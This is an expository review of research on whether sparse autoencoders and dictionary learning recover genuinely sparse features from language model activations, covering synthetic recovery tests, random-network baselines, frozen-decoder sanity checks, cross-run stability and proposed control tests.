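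They conclude that learning the dictionary is the main obstacle. But the encoder could still be part of the cause, since an SAE learns its directions from the codes its encoder produces. In the test with 100 features, the score for dictionary learning with FISTA rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of examples grew to 1,000, while more data did not close the gap for SAEs. With 10,000 features, the score for dictionary learning with FISTA fell to about 0.3, although FISTA still worked when given the true directions.

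Wang and colleagues tested whether giving the latents a fixed order helps recover features. Some features in their data were much more common than others. Their ordered SAE was trained to reconstruct activations from the first latent alone, then the first two, and so on. They prove that the best possible solution recovers the features exactly, in order of frequency, if the spark is greater than 2k. In training, the ordered SAE's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for a standard TopK SAE. Different runs of the standard SAE were more similar to each other (0.57) than to the true directions, so agreement between runs overstated how much they had recovered. In a second synthetic test, the ordered SAE was only about as consistent as the others.

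Plascencia's results show the widest gap between what dictionary learning can recover in principle and what it recovers in practice. In the main experiment, Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on 262,144 examples and counted a run as successful if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of the runs met this criterion. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the median feature's closest latent had a similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. Their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones.

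Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimisation procedure, also failed, though 1,100 of them had too few latents to succeed. Training for twice as long made almost no difference in the one setting where Plascencia tried it. Some of the experiments included nested features like "dog" and "animal", but recovery also failed in the experiments without them.

These results apply to one random set of directions and to basic SAEs with fairly weak penalties. Active features had values between 1 and 2, and even the strongest penalty would lower an isolated feature's value by only 0.01. Stronger penalties or a TopK limit might have recovered more features. The experiments do show that an SAE can reach a very low reconstruction error while recovering almost none of the features.

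### Choosing the number of active latents

In one of Plascencia's settings, the SAEs used about 123 active latents to reconstruct 64-dimensional activations in which only eight features were active. With that many latents, sparsity hardly constrains the dictionary. Any 64 linearly independent directions can reproduce every activation if their weights can be positive or negative, and adding the 64 opposite directions is enough if the weights must be non-negative. Accurate reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the dictionary matches the features.

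A TopK SAE lets the analyst set the number of active latents directly, but the analyst rarely knows the right number. Setting it too high causes the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions in a plane and never occur together. If only one latent can be active, a dictionary must contain those two directions to reconstruct the data perfectly. If two can be active, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane, together with their opposites, also gives a perfect reconstruction.

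If the limit on active latents is too low, the SAE learns distorted directions. Suppose each of the two features occurs alone in 4% of inputs at full strength, and both occur together in another 2%. An SAE with two latents may use only one of them at a time. If the latents have the true directions, the SAE loses one feature whenever both are present. It can lower its average error by tilting one latent towards the other feature, although this adds some error when the tilted latent's own feature occurs alone. The best tilt is 22.5°, which reduces the average squared error from 0.02 to about 0.012. With a third latent, the SAE could represent the pair separately and remove the error entirely.

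Neither solution recovers the features correctly, and more data would not help, because both minimise the error under that limit. The tilt depends on how often the features occur together. If both were present in 0.2% of inputs instead of 2%, the best tilt would be about 3°. A limit that is too low therefore distorts correlated features the most.

No fixed limit on active latents can be right for every input if the number of active features varies. With many independent, rare features and an average of ten active, exactly ten are active on only about 13% of inputs. A limit of ten is too low for about 42% of inputs and too high for about 46%. An L1 penalty lets the number of active latents vary, but the analyst still has to choose λ, which affects the average number. O'Neill and colleagues tried a range of penalties on data with a known number of active features. At each number of active latents,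 sparse coding matched the true values better than the SAE did, so choosing the right number would not by itself make the SAE's encoder as accurate as sparse coding.

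## Does finding a sparse dictionary show that the features were sparse?

An SAE limited to 20 active latents per input produces a sparse code even if the activations come from a Gaussian distribution, in which no direction corresponds to a rare feature. It might even reconstruct the activations fairly well. For example, if the distribution has 100 dimensions with equal variance, and the SAE has 200 latents that point both ways along 100 perpendicular axes, keeping the 20 largest latents on each input explains about 65% of the variance. This is because the largest coordinates of a Gaussian vector account for most of its squared length.

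Evidence of sparse features therefore has to come from something that the SAE's training did not guarantee.

### Why raw activations look Gaussian

It would be convenient to check for sparse features before training a dictionary, for example by measuring the kurtosis of the network's units. Unfortunately, adding up many sparse features hides them, as in the earlier layer with 10,000 features. Suppose each of n independent features is +1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2, and otherwise 0. Its variance is p and its fourth power also averages p, so its excess kurtosis (the kurtosis above that of a Gaussian) is p/p² − 3, or 1/p − 3. If a unit adds up all n features with weights of equal size, its excess kurtosis is n times smaller:

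(1/p − 3)/n = 1/(np) − 3/n ≈ 1/k

Here k = np is the average number of active features, and the approximation holds when p is small. With 100 active features, the excess kurtosis is about 0.01, compared with 3 for a Laplacian. The total number of features hardly matters, so 100 active features out of 10,000 look about as Gaussian as 100 out of a million.

With a million independent activations, an analyst could just about distinguish an excess kurtosis of 0.01 from zero, but the difference would be little evidence of sparse features. Even without sparse features, a Gaussian unit has an excess kurtosis of 0.03 if its variance differs between inputs with a standard deviation of only 10% of the mean variance.

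The sparse structure is easier to see along a feature's own direction than along a random one. Suppose 10,000 of these features have random directions in a layer of 1,000 units, with 100 active at a time. The excess kurtosis is about 0.03 along a random direction. It is about 0.8 along one feature's own direction, because that feature contributes its full value and the others contribute only interference. But nobody knows the features' directions in advance, and finding them takes a search like dictionary learning, which is the method in question.

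### Sparse latents from dense data

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out what the best possible dictionary looks like without assuming that sparse features produced the data. The analysis covers dictionaries with an L1 penalty, directions of length 1, non-negative values and an ideal encoder.

An L1 penalty can make a feature that is present on every input look like two rare features. The simplest example is a single quantity that varies continuously. Dorrell proves that the best dictionary needs at most two latents for it, pointing in opposite directions. This matches the opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues found among dense latents. If the quantity is Gaussian and the penalty is tiny, each latent is active on half of the inputs. A stronger penalty makes both latents active less often, because L1 sets small values to zero. If it removes everything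 within one standard deviation of the mean, each latent is active on 16% of inputs. If it removes everything within two, each is active on 2.3%. A slight change in the penalty does not affect how often a feature is active if the feature is always either absent or well above the threshold.

With enough latents, the best dictionary for any data, even a Gaussian cloud, can give every data point its own latent, so that only one is active per input. The earlier dictionary of stored activations is an example of such a code, and Dorrell explains why an L1 penalty favours it. As with the diagonal in the three-element dictionary, representing an activation with one latent that points straight at it gives a lower L1 penalty than adding two latents that point in different directions. Real dictionaries are much too narrow to give every data point its own latent, but widening them moves them closer to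 doing so.

Shi and colleagues describe two results by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues. In the first, on data from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. The second came from GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task that involves names in a sentence. One attribute, the position of a name, has two possible values but was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small and apparently meaningless set of prompts. One of the two values must hold for at least half of the prompts, so the rare activity of these latents doesn't reflect a rare attribute.

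The method also restricts which latents can be in the same dictionary. Dorrell shows that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another is, unless both have the same direction. A latent for Labradors therefore can't coexist with one for all dogs, even if the network represents both. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code. The SAE behaved as expected from its training objective, so the lack of such hierarchies in its dictionary is weak evidence that GPT-2 lacks them.

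This doesn't imply that dictionary learning destroys sparse features when they exist. Independent sparse features satisfy Dorrell's conditions, whatever the angles between their directions. But the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them and still be wrong.

### Dictionaries that people can read

People have believed in dictionaries mainly because they can make sense of them. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) applied sparse coding with an L1 penalty to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. To test whether the entries had become more meaningful, they took the four words with the highest values on one entry, added an intruder with a low value, and asked three judges to find it. In one example, the words were "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and the intruder,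 "identity". The judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. Guessing would give 20%.

Faruqui and colleagues required these vectors to be sparse, considering only settings that left at least 90% of the entries at zero. Even with 91% of their entries at zero, the vectors in one set still had about 270 nonzero entries, nearly as many as before, because they had grown from 300 entries to 3,000. The improvement in readability is better evidence, because the method did not require it. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues later used sparse coding to separate the different senses of a word within its vector.

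In 2023 Anthropic applied an SAE to a one-layer language model and examined some of the SAE's latents in detail. One responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Arabic characters are easy to count, so the script's rarity can be measured without the SAE. However, the number of latents that respond to Arabic depends on the SAE. In this one, a second latent responded to the Arabic prefix "al-" where the main latent failed to.

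The researchers also tested whether the model used this direction. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Dictionary learning uses only the activations, so training the dictionary did not guarantee this effect. An SAE trained on a second model, with different initial random weights, contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first latent's. No neuron matched the latent well, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of languages. These examples are strong evidence for a few rare features, but the researchers chose them because they were easy to analyse.

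Researchers have since repeated such interventions on much larger models. In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and setting selected latents to high values changed the model's output in ways that fitted the latents' descriptions. Shi and colleagues point out that these examples were selected successes, with strengths tuned by hand. In a later benchmark of methods for steering a model towards a concept, SAE latents scored 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2, while prompting scored 0.894. A 2026 study that used labelled examples to choose the latents came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning method, so the low score was partly due to a poor choice of latents.

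Steering shows that a direction affects the model, but not that the feature is rare. Steering along the direction of a dense feature, such as position in a sentence, could also change the output.

### The same scores from untrained networks

Readable latents might reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

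- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) left in place
- the trained model with its word embeddings replaced by new random noise at every token, so that its activations had no consistent relation to the text.

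All the SAEs in the main experiments had 32 active latents per token, so the five codes were equally sparse. Heap and colleagues scored each SAE by testing whether a language model's descriptions of 100 of the SAE's latents could predict which tokens activated those latents.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version that received noise scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality followed a broadly similar pattern. One could therefore use the scores to distinguish text from noise, but not a trained network from an untrained one.

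Random weights can preserve sparsity that is already in the data. If an activation is h = Wz and the next layer multiplies it by a random matrix M, the result is (MW)z. The feature directions change, but the feature values z stay exactly as sparse. Text has sparse features, such as the identity of the current token. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as more abstract features would.

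The size of the SAEs may also have mattered. They had 64 latents per dimension, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAEs could give every token its own latent. This might explain why randomised versions of the small models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

Random layers may also add apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data, either sums of sparse features or Gaussian noise, through a small random network. SAEs described the sums of sparse features much more sparsely than the noise before the network, but only slightly more sparsely after it, because the noise had become much easier to describe sparsely. They leave open whether random transformers mainly pass on sparsity from their inputs or add it.

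Other tests do separate trained networks from random ones. Shi and colleagues cite a study of models trained on chess moves, in which researchers tried to reconstruct the board from SAE latents. The best SAEs scored 0.85 for the trained model and 0.01 for a random one. A network has to compute the board from the list of moves, so random weights can't simply pass it on from the input. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference may also arise because useful chess concepts are not rare in the way that words are.

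Even the chess score needed a further control. At the first layer it was 0.52, although little information about the board was available there. When the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares, it fell to 0.01.

A high score doesn't show that training produced the features, but Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. Their result also doesn't show that SAEs invent sparse features, since individual tokens really are rare and the latents for them correctly describe the random network's activations.

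### Directions held near random values

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, they froze the decoder, which contains the latents' directions, at its random starting values. In another, they froze the encoder's weights. In a third, they let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher.

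The table gives results for SAEs with about 160 active latents. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.58 | About 0.6 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.60 | 0.63 |

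The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random start also scored almost as high on interpretability as the fully trained one (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics rather than of SAEs in general.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction is a loose restriction, because it lets a latent's direction turn by up to 37°. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to the starting direction, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The restricted SAE could therefore learn a good deal about the features, and the fully frozen versions did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

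The interpretability score mostly measures when a latent is active. That depends on the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is frozen or restricted. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Because some latents still scored that high, the score should be read with caution. Shi and colleagues cite an older experiment on the language model BERT, in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that scored highest along a direction. People found a pattern for 80% of the model's own units and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences.

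Another metric, sparse probing, measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as the sentiment of a review. With 73,728 latents to choose from, one may predict the concept well by chance. The fully trained SAE scored 0.72 and the restricted one 0.69. The gap widened when the test used the best five latents, which suggests that the trained latents predict better in combination.

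The editing results also depend on the SAE's layer. In the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, trained and restricted SAEs all scored around 0.5, so only one layer gave an informative comparison.

### Do separate training runs find the same latents?

If the data were a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all directions, every rotation of a dictionary would fit equally well. Nothing would lead SAEs with different random starting weights to the same directions, so agreement between runs is evidence of structure in the data.

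Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the same layer of a small Pythia model, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up latents from the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared, and for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B the figure was 30%. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a run appeared in none of the others, and some of these were easy to interpret.

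Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. But 42% is far more than chance would produce, since two random directions in a layer of this size almost never have a similarity as high as 0.7.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

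The unstable latents changed direction from run to run, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space, so they were not simply noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty features had random directions, and the SAEs recovered them almost perfectly. The other 20 lay in one plane, and their latents reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. These 20 features were as sparse as the rest, so unstable latents don't prove that sparse features are absent.

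Some of the disagreement comes from too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one setting, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token run. More data doesn't remove the disagreement entirely, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% when they trained on up to 10 billion tokens.

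Stability across runs did distinguish a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights. Few of the random model's latents were stable, although their descriptions could still score well. This seems to conflict with the idea that random networks pass on single tokens, which should be the same in every run. But these SAEs had only 16,384 latents for about 50,000 tokens, so different runs may have covered different tokens or mixtures of them.

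The training method also affects agreement. Both studies found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. In the GPT-2 tests, only 0.3% of L1 latents were unstable, but the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for TopK). *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to training that makes runs agree more. It also reports that the apparent stability of another method came from starting every run with the same weights. Researchers who use agreement as evidence therefore need to check that their runs started from different weights.

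### Tests that separate found from imposed sparsity

| Test | What the analyst compares | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate data | Real activations and Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance | The activations have structure beyond pairwise correlations |
| Untrained network | The trained network and the same network with random weights | Training added something to the structure of the input |
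| Planted features | The SAE's directions and features the analyst put into the data | The method can find sparse features under these conditions |
| Causal effects | Edits to a few latents and equally large edits along random directions | The network uses the latents' directions |

A Gaussian cloud can serve as surrogate data because it contains no sparse features, whatever its covariance. If an SAE reconstructs real activations much better than a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, using the same number of latents and the same L0, the covariance alone can't explain the difference. This test is similar to Graham and Field's comparison of photographs with noise. Shi and colleagues cite a partial version of it from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 OpenAI paper. Excluding a constant term, doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by about 16% on GPT-2 activations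 but only 3% on Gaussian data.

The Gaussian data in that test had the same number of dimensions as the activations, but not the same covariance. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they fill fewer dimensions in practice and a growing dictionary covers them faster, which may explain some of the difference. A fair surrogate should match the full covariance, and ideally also how much the activations vary in length. Even then, a better reconstruction of the real data could reflect clusters or curved features rather than sparse ones.

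Comparing a trained network with one whose weights have been randomised tests where the structure came from, so a small difference between them doesn't mean that the features are not sparse. The comparison is most useful for properties that a network has to compute, such as the position on a chessboard. A random network is likely to do well on properties that are visible in the input.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. That 67% is hardly better than the 65% that the simple axis dictionary achieves on a Gaussian cloud. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the other three types missed sparse features that could be found.

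In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times rarer than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct well while missing nearly all the rare features.

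Planted features can also expose bad metrics. Shi and colleagues describe an audit by David Chanin that scored a dictionary made of true feature directions with exactly correct values. On one common metric, that dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few latents in GPT-2 small could have the same effect as replacing an activation with one from a different prompt. Dictionaries with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones, which was not the case in some of the comparisons by Korznikov and colleagues. Limiting the number of edits makes the test stricter, because changing many latents can reproduce almost any activation, even with poor directions.

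An edit still shows only that the network uses a direction. To show that the corresponding feature is rare, the analyst has to count, without relying on the SAE, how often the property occurs, as Anthropic did with Arabic characters. This is easy for a script or a word, but much harder for an abstract feature that nobody knows how to identify except from when its latent is active.
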